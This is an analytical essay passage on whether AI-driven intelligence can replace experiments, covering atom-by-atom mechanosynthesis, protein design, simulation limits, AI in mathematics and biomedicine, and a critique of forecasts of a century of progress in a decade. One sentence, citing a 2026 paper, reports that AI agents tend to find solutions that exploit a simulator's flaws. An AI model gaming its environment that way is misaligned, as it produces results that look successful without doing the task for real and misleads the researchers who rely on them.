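The US Congress asked for a study of whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together by themselves, could be used for manufacturing. In *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in a review of federal nanotechnology research, the National Research Council concluded that it could be used to make materials and simple devices, but that it was limited for complex products because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If each part has a one in 10,000 chance of going wrong, a product with 10,000 parts will be perfect only 37 percent of the time, and one with 100,000 parts almost never.

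The committee also considered Drexler's proposals. It did not find them impossible and agreed that his arguments used accepted scientific knowledge. But the proposals depended on tools that nobody could yet build, and showing that a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it". The same is true of crystals. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency the proposed systems would reach, or the best path towards them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

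Drexler has since called these recommendations favourable, which is fair, but they left the question open, and only experiments could settle it.

### What laboratories have built since

Experimenters already had a suitable tool in the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a fine tip just above a surface and measures the tiny current that flows between them. The tip can also push atoms around. By 2006, researchers had used one of these microscopes to remove single hydrogen atoms from silicon and to place single phosphorus atoms in a crystal. Chemists later found a way to react molecules without "fingers" to hold them in position. As *Constructing covalent organic nanoarchitectures molecule by molecule via scanning probe manipulation* (2021) points out, a flat surface can line up the molecules instead. But the structures people make this way are mostly flat.

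CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has come closest so far to what Drexler described. Its researchers include Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who have worked on molecular manufacturing for decades. Nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of an ordinary tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem. The researchers make the end of the probe flat and scatter identical molecules, designed for the purpose, on the surface below. Each molecule acts as a sharp tip of known structure, and the structure is built on the flat end of the probe. The first paper reported removing hydrogen atoms.

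In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) went on to add atoms. Their molecule is a small cage on three legs that holds up a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. They first remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to create a reactive site, and use a voltage to knock off the iodine. They switch the voltage off and bring the site towards the molecule in steps of 0.05 nanometres. The carbon pair bonds to the silicon, and when they pull the silicon back, the pair breaks away from the cage.

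This placed the carbon correctly in 184 of 197 attempts. The team made an X-shaped pattern from nine pairs and made chains of four carbon atoms by joining new pairs to ones already in place. The hardest of the four steps they tested worked in 27 of 32 attempts. The patterns lasted for days to weeks at 4 K.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on the design of the molecule. On bare silicon, the same molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. A germanium atom joined the carbon pair to the cage. The calculated strengths of the germanium–carbon and silicon–carbon bonds are almost equal, at 5.21 and 5.18 eV, so it was hard to predict which would break. The chemists replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the strength of the bond to the cage to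 5.49 eV, and gave the molecule shorter legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K.

These results largely answer the "sticky fingers" objection, since the chemists can choose in advance whether the molecule will let go. They also support Smalley's view that chemistry is subtle, because changing one atom in the cage helped make an unreliable reaction reliable. His "very, very short list" now has a few entries, all on one material and at very low temperatures.

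These results are still very far from what a factory would need. A run of 163 successes in a row is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2 percent, around two million times what Drexler's simplest machine could tolerate. The researchers can inspect each step and correct some mistakes, but that is slow. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a single machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need more than a million years to assemble it. Manufacturing would therefore need vast numbers of machines, which would have to make one another, and nobody has built even one such machine.

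### The route through proteins

Drexler had proposed a different starting point in 1981. Cells already build proteins to exact specifications, so people who could design proteins could use them as the first molecular machines, then use those machines to build better ones. But nobody could reliably predict how a chain of amino acids would fold. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* (2024), Drexler argues that AI has removed this obstacle after 40 years of disappointing progress. He cites DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and newer programs that design proteins.

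Protein designers have made progress. In 2022 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported designed proteins that assemble into a ring around an axle. Microscope images showed the parts in several positions, but nothing drove them to turn. In 2025 the group reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multistep reaction. Neither is a machine that can be programmed to build different things.

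Drexler acknowledges that a long chain of developments remains, from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to set the pace. That seems too confident, because AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and there is no comparable record of mechanosynthetic reactions. The experiments in Ottawa suggest that the bottleneck for now is a shortage of tested, reliable reactions. There is also reason to be cautious about dates, since Drexler was right in 1981 that people could design proteins, but it took about four decades for this to become routine.

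### What each project lacks

The table separates the two forms of making matter from energy, because they have different bottlenecks.

| Project | What it lacks | What would bring it forward most |
|---|---|---|
| Gold from other elements | Know-how, at an acceptable cost | Cheap fast neutrons |
| Matter with equal antimatter | Know-how, and a great deal of energy | More efficient accelerators and cheaper power |
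| A net surplus of matter | A phenomenon, and perhaps a fundamental law | A discovery in particle physics |
| Materials designed by computer | Intermediate knowledge of how solids form | More and better-analysed synthesis experiments |
| Objects built atom by atom | Intermediate knowledge of reactions, then know-how | More tested reactions, then machines that can run them in parallel |

Only the surplus of matter over antimatter requires advances in fundamental science in the strict sense. A few designed materials, such as a superconductor that works in everyday conditions, may also depend on an undiscovered phenomenon.

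## Whether more intelligence can stand in for experiments

Chemists who make computer-designed materials or build objects atom by atom mainly lack intermediate knowledge, which follows in principle from known laws. A good enough reasoner might therefore work it out without a laboratory. If so, a large increase in intelligence would quickly supply most of what is missing.

This argument assumes that physicists know the laws governing ordinary matter and that somebody can compute their consequences, at least to a close enough approximation. If both assumptions are true, a sufficiently strong reasoner should need few experiments.

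### The laws of ordinary matter

In 1929 Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, wrote that the laws behind much of physics and all of chemistry were completely known. He said the remaining difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve, and he recommended looking for practical approximations. James Chadwick identified the neutron three years later, but this hardly affected chemistry, where a nucleus acts as little more than a heavy charged point. The discovery mattered greatly for nuclear energy, which Dirac's claim didn't cover.

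The physicist Sean Carroll defends a broader version in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), arguing that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in biology, chemistry and technology. He relies on effective field theory, a method for describing nature up to some energy without knowing what happens beyond it. An undiscovered heavy particle can still affect low-energy events, but the size of the effect is roughly the square of the ratio of the event's energy to the energy needed to make the particle. Chemical reactions involve at most about 10 eV per atom, and colliders have searched up to about 10¹² eV, so a particle too heavy for the colliders would typically change chemistry by about one part in 10²² or less. A lighter particle that interacted noticeably with electrons or nuclei would already have turned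 up in collisions between them.

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a computer science blog, objects that leading thinkers in many periods, including the ancient Greeks and Newton's successors, would have claimed to know the physics of everyday life. But physicists in 1890 could not explain everyday facts such as why hot iron glows red or why the sun keeps shining. Today's theory has no comparable failure at everyday energies, and Carroll can state where it should stop working. He does not claim to have a proof, and he says that knowing these laws is different from understanding what they produce at higher levels. The premise is probably true of materials, machines and living things.

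### Computing the consequences

The premise about computation is much weaker. An exact quantum description of N particles that can each point up or down needs a number for every combination, or 2^N numbers, so doubling a computer's memory makes room for one more particle. Ten particles need 1,024 numbers, fifty need about 10¹⁵, and 300 need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

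Chemists therefore approximate. One of the most reliable methods for small molecules requires work that grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 128. Density functional theory, which DeepMind used to check its crystals, needs only about eight times as much work when the size doubles. The theory would be exact if anyone knew the correct formula for how the electrons' energy depends on their density. Chemists use approximate formulas, which work well for many solids but badly where electrons strongly avoid one another. The standard versions predicted that the parent compound of the first copper-oxide superconductors was a metal, but it is an insulator. Another copper oxide holds the current temperature record for superconductivity at ordinary pressure.

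A better reasoner could find better approximations. Computer scientists have good reasons to think that no method, even on a quantum computer, can be both fast and accurate for every arrangement of electrons, but inventors only need methods that work for useful arrangements.

Scale also makes living things hard to simulate. A bacterium has about 10¹¹ atoms and can divide every twenty minutes. Atoms vibrate so fast that a simulation must advance in steps of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so simulating twenty minutes would take 6 × 10¹⁷ steps. At a thousand operations per atom per step, a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second, about as fast as the largest machines today, would need roughly two million years. The simulation would also use simplified forces that cannot show chemical bonds breaking.

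Engineers design bridges without simulating their atoms, and a reasoner could likewise use concepts that apply at a larger scale, but it would need a way to find them. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws but denied that anyone could start from those laws and reconstruct the world. He thought that each level, from particles to chemistry to cells, needs new concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding the laws.

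One of his examples is ammonia, whose nitrogen atom sits to one side of a triangle of hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen passes back and forth through the triangle about 30 billion times a second, so a state of the molecule that does not change over time must include both positions equally. Chemists still think of ammonia as a lopsided pyramid, and Anderson challenged readers to predict its behaviour from quantum mechanics without that picture. In heavier molecules the flipping becomes too slow to measure. A sugar molecule stays in one form, which is what a chemist most needs to know about it, and a calculation that produced only the exact symmetrical state would miss this.

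Superconductivity is a harder test. According to Anderson, physicists had every law they needed to explain it thirty years before anybody did. Many of the best theorists tried during those years, including Richard Feynman, who said in 1956 that they lacked imagination. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer produced the theory the following year. This suggests that more intelligence would have helped, so Anderson's argument counts against calculating everything from the basic laws more than against intelligence. But experiments helped too. In 1950, physicists found that heavier isotopes of mercury superconduct at slightly lower temperatures, which implied that vibrating atoms were involved.

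Once theorists have the right concepts, they can predict a phenomenon before anyone observes it. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a graduate student, predicted that the electron pairs in superconductors would flow through a thin insulating barrier without a voltage. Experimenters confirmed this within about a year, and the effect is now used in extremely sensitive magnetic detectors. Anderson thought Josephson would probably not have found the effect without the theory of the 1950s.

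### Facts that do not follow from the laws

The laws of physics allow far more organisms than exist. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, and its sequence is a result of billions of years of accidents. No amount of reasoning from quantum mechanics would reveal that sequence, how a brain is wired, or which proteins a tumour makes.

In 2024 an international team published a map of a fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Researchers had cut the brain into some 7,000 slices and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software then traced most of the neurons through the images, and people corrected its mistakes. Machine intelligence saved a great deal of manual tracing, but it needed images that could only be made by slicing and photographing a real brain.

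*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems cannot establish causes by searching old data, such as medical records, instead of running experiments, unless they make further assumptions. Such data only show what went together under past conditions. Simulations let a researcher intervene, but they are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's flaws. The paper therefore recommends using old data and simulations to discard weak hypotheses before testing the rest.

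The history of hormone therapy supports both sides. In the 1980s and 1990s, women who took hormones after menopause had fewer heart attacks than women who did not, and many doctors concluded that the hormones were protective. In 2002 a large randomized trial found slightly more heart attacks among women taking a common combination of hormones. Miguel Hernán and colleagues then reanalysed the older records, following women from the moment they started treatment, as the trial had done, and got results much closer to the trial's. Better reasoning could have extracted most of the answer from existing data, but researchers only knew there was an error to correct because of the trial.

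### Learning more from each experiment

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would be extremely dangerous, accept that even a civilization of very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for experimental results. But in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, they argue that the wait would be much shorter than people expect. A better reasoner may notice that earlier observations already contain the answer, think of a faster test, or run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. It may also combine several experiments into one and separate the results afterwards, or build a device that works whichever theory is true.

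Leo Szilard planned to test all 92 elements for a chain reaction, but testing them in mixtures could in principle have cut the number of tests from as many as 92 to seven. Suppose that exactly one element works, and that any mixture containing it gives a clear signal. If the elements are numbered from 1 to 92 in binary, each number can be written with seven digits. Each of seven mixtures then corresponds to one digit position and contains every element whose number has a 1 there. All seven mixtures can be tested at once, and the positive and negative results give the digits of the right element's number. In practice, some elements absorb neutrons and would have hidden the signal.

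Six yes-or-no tests could not have been enough, however cleverly they were designed, because they can distinguish only 64 possibilities. The only ways to need fewer tests are to get more information from each one or to rule out some elements beforehand. A physicist who already suspected that the heaviest nuclei were unstable could have started with uranium.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Albert Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little data. His theory matched a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so they think careful people could have accepted it without waiting eight years for the 1919 eclipse. The wait was under four years, because Einstein completed the theory in November 1915. Eight years is roughly the time from his 1911 prediction, which gave half the correct bending of starlight. A 1914 eclipse expedition might have refuted that prediction, but the First World War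 prevented the measurement. Einstein corrected the figure by reasoning alone, which supports their case, but his earlier error also shows why other physicists wanted a test.

Einstein was looking for a law, which, unlike a genome, may be short enough to guess from a few clues. He is also one of the great successes in physics. Since the 1970s, many able physicists have looked for a quantum theory of gravity with hardly any relevant measurements and still do not agree on one.

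The Human Genome Project is a more ordinary example. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers did most of the sequencing in the last two years using better methods and machines. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that intelligent people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. That is fair, but the project still took 13 years, and it left out about 8 percent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines could not read reliably. Researchers completed the sequence in 2022, after engineers developed machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

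Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." He thinks people who hold this belief confuse intelligence with work, because an AI could have ideas but would get results only by building prototypes, running experiments and failing. Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery and raise questions that people would not think of, but he thinks a goal such as immortality would require many generations of experiments on living organisms.

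Kelly and his opponents therefore agree that intelligence would help and that some waiting would remain, but they disagree about how much. Kelly's own example, a drug against ageing, could support either side. A trial would take decades if researchers judged the drug by when people died, but it might take only a year or two if they had a blood test that reliably predicted death. Checking that the test works would take decades if they started now, but perhaps only months if they used blood frozen in the 1990s from people whose later lives are on record. Someone who thought of using stored blood would save a great deal of time, provided the right samples had been kept.

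In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, Nathan DeBardeleben (2026) argues that if machines did nearly all computer-based research better, faster and more cheaply than people, science would be held back by a shortage of four things: ways to select worthwhile questions, physical access to experiments, validation of results, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. He does not predict that machines will reach this point. He recognizes that capable machines should also get better at selection and validation, since both involve reasoning, but no model can use a measurement that nobody has made.

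DeBardeleben illustrates this with an imaginary search for a material that survives extreme conditions. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions and use simulations to reduce them to forty. The programme chooses six to make, but has enough instrument time to measure only two. Ten times as many proposals would not lead to a third measurement, though better simulations might improve the choice of the two. He works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which owns the kind of facilities he expects to become more valuable, but the arithmetic does not depend on where he works.

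Physical limits can also change over time. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, while the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years, or about tenfold in thirty years. Engineers could keep improving sequencing machines, but clinical trials need volunteers. If AI helps doctors tailor treatments to smaller groups of patients, finding enough volunteers for each trial could become harder.

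### Mathematics

Mathematicians need no physical experiments, so mathematics shows what happens when thinking is almost the only input to research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written after the company gave it about 4,000 open problems. According to DeBardeleben, the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results, and an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers a different problem, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of the problems.

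Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, although somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the proofs without a Lean version may contain errors. At the time of the release, independent mathematicians had not reviewed most of this material. DeBardeleben expects formal checking, review and correction to become the slow part of the work.

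He gives another example from the study of networks. The problem is to find the largest number of points a network can have if no point has more than a certain number of connections and any two points are within a certain number of steps. Mathematicians keep a table of the best known answers for 126 versions of this problem. By 7 October 2026, they had recorded 192 improvements that year, covering 80 of the versions. A computer can check each proposed network exactly. DeBardeleben cautions that records from earlier years are incomplete and that the timing does not prove AI caused the increase.

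These results suggest that more intelligence can lead to much more discovery where computers can check the answers. The direct benefit to technology may take longer to appear, since mathematics papers are among the furthest from patents. Faster algorithms are an exception, because programmers can use them without building anything physical. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general method, which dated from 1969.

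### Proteins and antibiotics

Protein folding seems to support the known-laws argument, because a protein's sequence largely determines its shape and AI can now predict the shape from the sequence. In 2011, a group at D. E. Shaw Research used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate folding from the forces between atoms, but only for twelve small proteins that fold unusually fast.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already determined. AlphaFold 2 also compares related proteins from many species, because two positions in the chain that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. Ross King (2026) says in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that the databases and methods biologists had built for comparing sequences directly enabled AlphaFold. Its public database now has predicted structures for more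 than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for every structure in the training data.

AlphaFold therefore shows that intelligence can multiply the value of experiments, but not that it can replace them. By a common estimate, determining a protein structure costs around $100,000, so the laboratory work behind AlphaFold's training data cost about $17 billion. Its predictions are also less reliable where data is scarce, as with proteins that have few known relatives or that change shape as they work.

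The search for antibiotics gives a rough measure of how many experiments a model can save. In 2020 a team at MIT reported training a neural network on 2,335 compounds that they had tested against the bacterium *E. coli*. About 5 percent of the compounds had stopped it from growing. The network then ranked about 6,000 other compounds. The team tested the 99 most promising, and 51 stopped *E. coli* from growing. One of these, which they named halicin, kills bacteria in an unusual way.

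A researcher needs about twenty tests to find one active compound at a success rate of 5 percent, and about two at 52 percent. Perfect predictions would still require one test to confirm the result, so even a much better model could only halve the remaining number. Building the training set took 2,335 tests, which is worthwhile if researchers use it many times. Killing bacteria in a dish is only the beginning of developing a drug, and the network did not shorten trials in people.

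### How fast biomedical research could go

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, looked at whole research projects. They based two scenarios on 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. In the near-term scenario, AI doubles the speed of both thinking and laboratory work. The second scenario assumes much more advanced AI, which makes thinking 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster.

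The researchers applied these figures to an imaginary three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work. Three of the laboratory months are spent waiting for biological processes such as cell growth, and the researchers assume this time cannot be shortened. The table gives the resulting project length in months.

| Speed of thinking | Laboratory work as now | Laboratory work twice as fast | Laboratory work 25 times as fast |
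|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Twice as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

Thinking 100 times faster makes the project only about three times faster if the laboratory work takes as long as before. The benefit of each doubling also shrinks quickly. Doubling today's speed of thinking cuts the project from 36 months to 24 (an elasticity of about 0.6), but going from 100 times today's speed to 200 times would save less than four days (an elasticity of about 0.01). In the fastest scenario, the three months of waiting take up more than four-fifths of the project.

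The speed-ups are uncertain. One of the largest, a factor of 75 to 300, comes from comparing a program that wrote a Wikipedia-style article in eight minutes with editors who said such articles took them 10 to 40 hours. The study also counts ethics approval and publication as thinking, although much of the delay comes from waiting for other people. One source it cites found that peer review took 17 weeks, and another found that reviewers spent about six hours on each review.

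Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the most optimistic speed-up figures with projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought the figure was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same about running experiments and about generating hypotheses. They found large gains in writing papers and getting approvals more plausible. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately. Eight people is a very small sample, and experts can underestimate a technology that would change their own work, but these researchers know from experience which parts of a project take the most time.

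The study assumes by design that researchers keep using today's methods, so it leaves out much of what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. A better reasoner might replace an animal experiment with a simulation or choose a project that is more likely to succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail. If better reasoning doubled the success rate to two in ten, each approved drug would require five candidates on average instead of ten, even if no trial ran faster.

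### New phenomena

It is hard to tell whether an AI system has discovered something new, because it learns from what people have already published. A 2026 *Nature* paper on Google's Co-Scientist includes a case that shows this difficulty. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had found that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by acquiring tails from different viruses. They had confirmed this in the laboratory but had not yet published it. When they asked Co-Scientist to explain the spread, it ranked the same idea first after about two days of computing.

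The result is impressive, though the group had already published part of the answer in 2023, when they reported that this DNA uses virus tails. Co-Scientist might have saved them years if they could have used it from the start, but they would still have needed experiments to learn that its top-ranked hypothesis was right. DeBardeleben notes that in other tests of the system, experts chose which of its proposals to try in a laboratory.

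Robots can do some of the confirming. King led the team that built Adam, a robotic system that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes are responsible for particular enzymes, then chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them. He describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way, and his team checked some of its conclusions by hand. Adam's findings in 2009 were intermediate knowledge about one organism, not a new kind of effect.

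More thinking about the same material may also stop producing very new ideas. DeBardeleben cites a system that generated scientific ideas by linking concepts in a network for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding concepts and connections, but the new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point. He suggests that at some point an experiment is more useful than another round.

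### Which shortages respond most to intelligence

More intelligence can help a great deal or hardly at all in gaining intermediate knowledge. It helped a great deal with proteins because laboratories had already measured so many of them. Atom-by-atom construction has no such stock of data, so more intelligence would at first mostly help chemists choose which reactions to try. It helps least with facts about slow processes in living people, because researchers still have to wait for a disease to progress, however fast they think.

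More intelligence is much more likely to reveal an unknown phenomenon without new experiments if evidence of it already exists. A better reasoner could probably have found fission in Enrico Fermi's 1934 results, but not in anything published before the discovery of the neutron. Nobody knows how many unrecognized effects today's published data contain, so people can reasonably disagree about how many phenomena a sudden increase in intelligence would reveal.

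Physicists looking for a new fundamental law have observations that established theories don't explain, including the surplus of matter over antimatter. Over decades, they have developed many new theories that fit these observations, and experiments have not yet ruled out enough of them to leave only one. A measurement that distinguishes between these theories would help more than another good theory, unless the new theory also suggested a cheaper measurement.

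Part of know-how is design, which software can already speed up. The rest comes from building and running equipment, which takes time however good the design is.

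## The forecast of a century of progress in a decade

More intelligence would speed up some kinds of research far more than others, so its effect on technology as a whole depends on how the fast and slow parts combine. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse make the fullest case that the overall effect would be enormous. They argue that once AI systems do as much research thinking as all human researchers put together, the next decade would probably bring at least a century of technological progress.

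They call this starting point parity, and think AI will probably reach it within two decades. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much. Human research effort grows about 4 percent a year. In 2025 they estimated that the number of AI researchers companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year companies had 2.5 times as much hardware and a model of a given ability cost a tenth as much to run. Even if this growth slowed sharply after parity, total research effort would rise far faster than it ever has.

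### The equation

To convert research effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4).

Here A is the level of technology, measured by productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. S is research effort, and α is a constant chosen to fit past growth.

The exponent is 0.75 rather than 1 because people working at the same time often repeat one another's work. Doubling the number of researchers therefore makes technology grow only about 1.7 times as fast, and multiplying it by 100 makes technology grow about 32 times as fast. The exponent could be closer to 1 for AI. The economists Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that about half of the apparent duplication is a fall in average ability, because the most able people become researchers first. Adding copies of an AI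 system would not lower average ability.

The exponent of −2.4 means progress makes further progress harder. If the level of technology doubles and research effort stays the same, growth falls to less than a fifth of its old rate, and restoring that rate takes about nine times the effort.

The main evidence for this comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared rates of progress with the number of researchers behind them. For the economy as a whole, they estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. That number has risen about twentyfold since 1930, but productivity has grown no faster, so each researcher now adds about a twentieth as much to the growth rate. They found similar declines in particular fields. By the time of the study, doubling the number of transistors on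 a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The finding depends on measuring progress in percentages, since a 2 percent rise in productivity is a larger absolute improvement today than in 1930.

Many pairs of exponents would fit this record, which is mainly that technology has grown by about 1.25 percent a year while research effort grew by about 4 percent. Bloom and colleagues get an exponent of −3.1 instead of −2.4 if they assume no duplication. The choice doesn't matter much, because even exponents of 0.5 and −1.6 would leave the forecast well above a century of progress. A more serious worry is that the record covers a twentyfold rise in effort over most of a century, while the forecast applies the same equation to a rise of many millionfold in ten years.

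### How much effort a century of progress needs

A century of growth at 1.25 percent a year makes productivity about 3.5 times higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting this into a decade would take roughly a 600-fold rise in research effort. Effort would have to jump 21.5-fold to make technology advance ten times as fast straight away, since 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It would then have to grow by 40 percent a year, ten times the usual rate, to keep up that speed as ideas got harder to find. Over the decade, this growth would multiply effort by another 29. If effort instead rose steadily from its present level, they estimate it would have to double every year, a rise of about 1,000-fold over the decade.

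MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario far exceeds this. It assumes that electricity shortages have stopped companies from using more computing power to train models, and that AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, better algorithms still multiply AI research effort by 2.5 and additional hardware doubles it. Research effort therefore grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. (A later passage in the paper says ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match these growth rates.) They estimate that productivity would then rise about 50-fold, equal to more than 300 years of progress. In their aggressive scenario, AI does speed up its own improvement, and research effort rises a hundred-trillion-fold.

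### Allowing for experiments

So far, the calculation treats research as pure thinking. To allow for laboratories, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace S with

C^0.7 × P^0.3,

where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. The weight of 70 percent comes from the share of American research spending that pays for labour. That share is an imperfect guide, because many of these workers spend their days running equipment. On the other hand, AI might take over some of the work that now counts as non-labour spending.

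The table below gives the equation's solutions when thinking grows at a steady rate for ten years. The last column is for the case where physical inputs don't grow.

| Rise in thinking over the decade | Years of progress if only thinking counts | Years of progress with a 70 percent weight on thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000-fold | 81 | 46 |
| 10,000-fold | 126 | 72 |
| Ten-million-fold (conservative) | 280 | 171 |
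| Hundred-trillion-fold (aggressive) | 660 | 430 |

These results are somewhat lower than the paper's own. A century of progress requires roughly a 2,700-fold rise in the first column, not 1,000-fold, and the conservative scenario gives 280 years instead of more than 300. But the forecast still holds after both corrections and with the 70 percent weight.

The forecast survives mainly because the formula multiplies the two inputs together, so enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In the conservative scenario, the thinking term, C^0.7, rises about 79,000-fold. Today's laboratories, with no additional equipment, would therefore match the output of 79,000 times as many researchers working in 79,000 times as many laboratories. That is hard to believe of a field such as drug development, where researchers have to wait for patients to respond.

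In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a less favorable formula, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. If researchers start with the tasks they can do in parallel, then as their numbers grow they run out of such tasks and must wait for experiments that have to happen one after another. The growth rate of technology might then rise only with the logarithm of research effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.6 percentage points. Starting from 1.5 percent, a ten-million-fold increase would raise growth to 19.6 percent a year. That is not far above 15 percent, which is ten times the usual rate, so MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their case is no longer clear, especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

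The case for a century of progress in a decade is weaker than its proponents suggest, because growth would reach 19.6 percent only at the end of the decade. If effort rose steadily, growth would average about 10.6 percent, which gives about 70 years of progress in the decade. Restoring the exponent of −2.4 would cut this to about 35 years, which would still be extraordinary.

### Their reasons for expecting a century anyway

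MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century in a decade more likely than not, and give three reasons.

One reason is that overall progress is an average, so fast progress in mathematics, computer science and subjects that rely on simulation could make up for slow progress in fields such as particle physics. But if only fields making up a fifth of the economy speed up, they would have to advance 46 times as fast as before for average progress to be ten times faster. The conservative scenario might allow that in software. However, an industry that improves very quickly often shrinks as a share of the economy, because its products become cheap and people buy only somewhat more of them. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business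 income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent in the late 1990s to 3.0 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge the problem in a footnote. Progress in mathematics also tends to reach inventors slowly, so this reason supports the forecast better for mathematics than for technology.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to design much better experiments, and investors to pay for many more of them. Better design can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but only up to a point. Funding more experiments is a more convincing answer because experiments are the scarce input. But laboratories and their equipment take time to build. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that new power stations and high-tech factories usually take one to three years, and the fastest example they found took ten months. In a separate calculation, they imagine automated factories that build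 more factories, doubling in number every two and a half years. If laboratories multiplied that fast, there would be 16 times as many after a decade, while the amount of thinking would have increased ten-million-fold.

Their remaining reason is that AI researchers would have advantages no person has. An AI could study one branch of mathematics for the equivalent of a million years, become an expert in many fields, and concentrate on one problem for thousands of lifetimes. Expertise in many fields would be valuable, since the laser had to wait partly for people who knew both quantum theory and radio engineering, and fission had to wait for chemists and physicists to understand each other's results. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise suggests that AI could help because each human researcher can master a shrinking share of human knowledge.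 But all these advantages amount to more or better thinking, so they do little to relieve a shortage of experiments.

### No separate term for basic discovery

Evenson and Kislev's search model separates basic knowledge from applied research, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation has only A, the level of technology. The discovery of fission and a better way to stack shelves both enter the equation only through their effect on productivity. New laws, phenomena and intermediate knowledge all contributed to growth in the past century, so the constants fitted to that growth reflect the rate at which people made those discoveries. The equation therefore implies that as thinking increases many-millionfold, discoveries will keep pace or other improvements will replace them.

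The second possibility is realistic for total progress. In the search model, a millionfold increase in trials could move technology more than a century ahead without any acceleration in basic science. So a forecast of very rapid productivity growth could be right even if nobody found a new phenomenon.

The equation is much less informative about particular technologies. To show what a century in a decade would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events after 1925 happening ten times as fast, with physicists discovering fission in mid-1926 and testing an atomic bomb in early 1927. But even with abundant researchers, physicists in 1925 would still have had to discover the neutron, then discover that it splits uranium. If those discoveries had taken until 1930, there would have been no bomb in 1927, though faster progress in chemistry and radio could have kept average progress on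 schedule.

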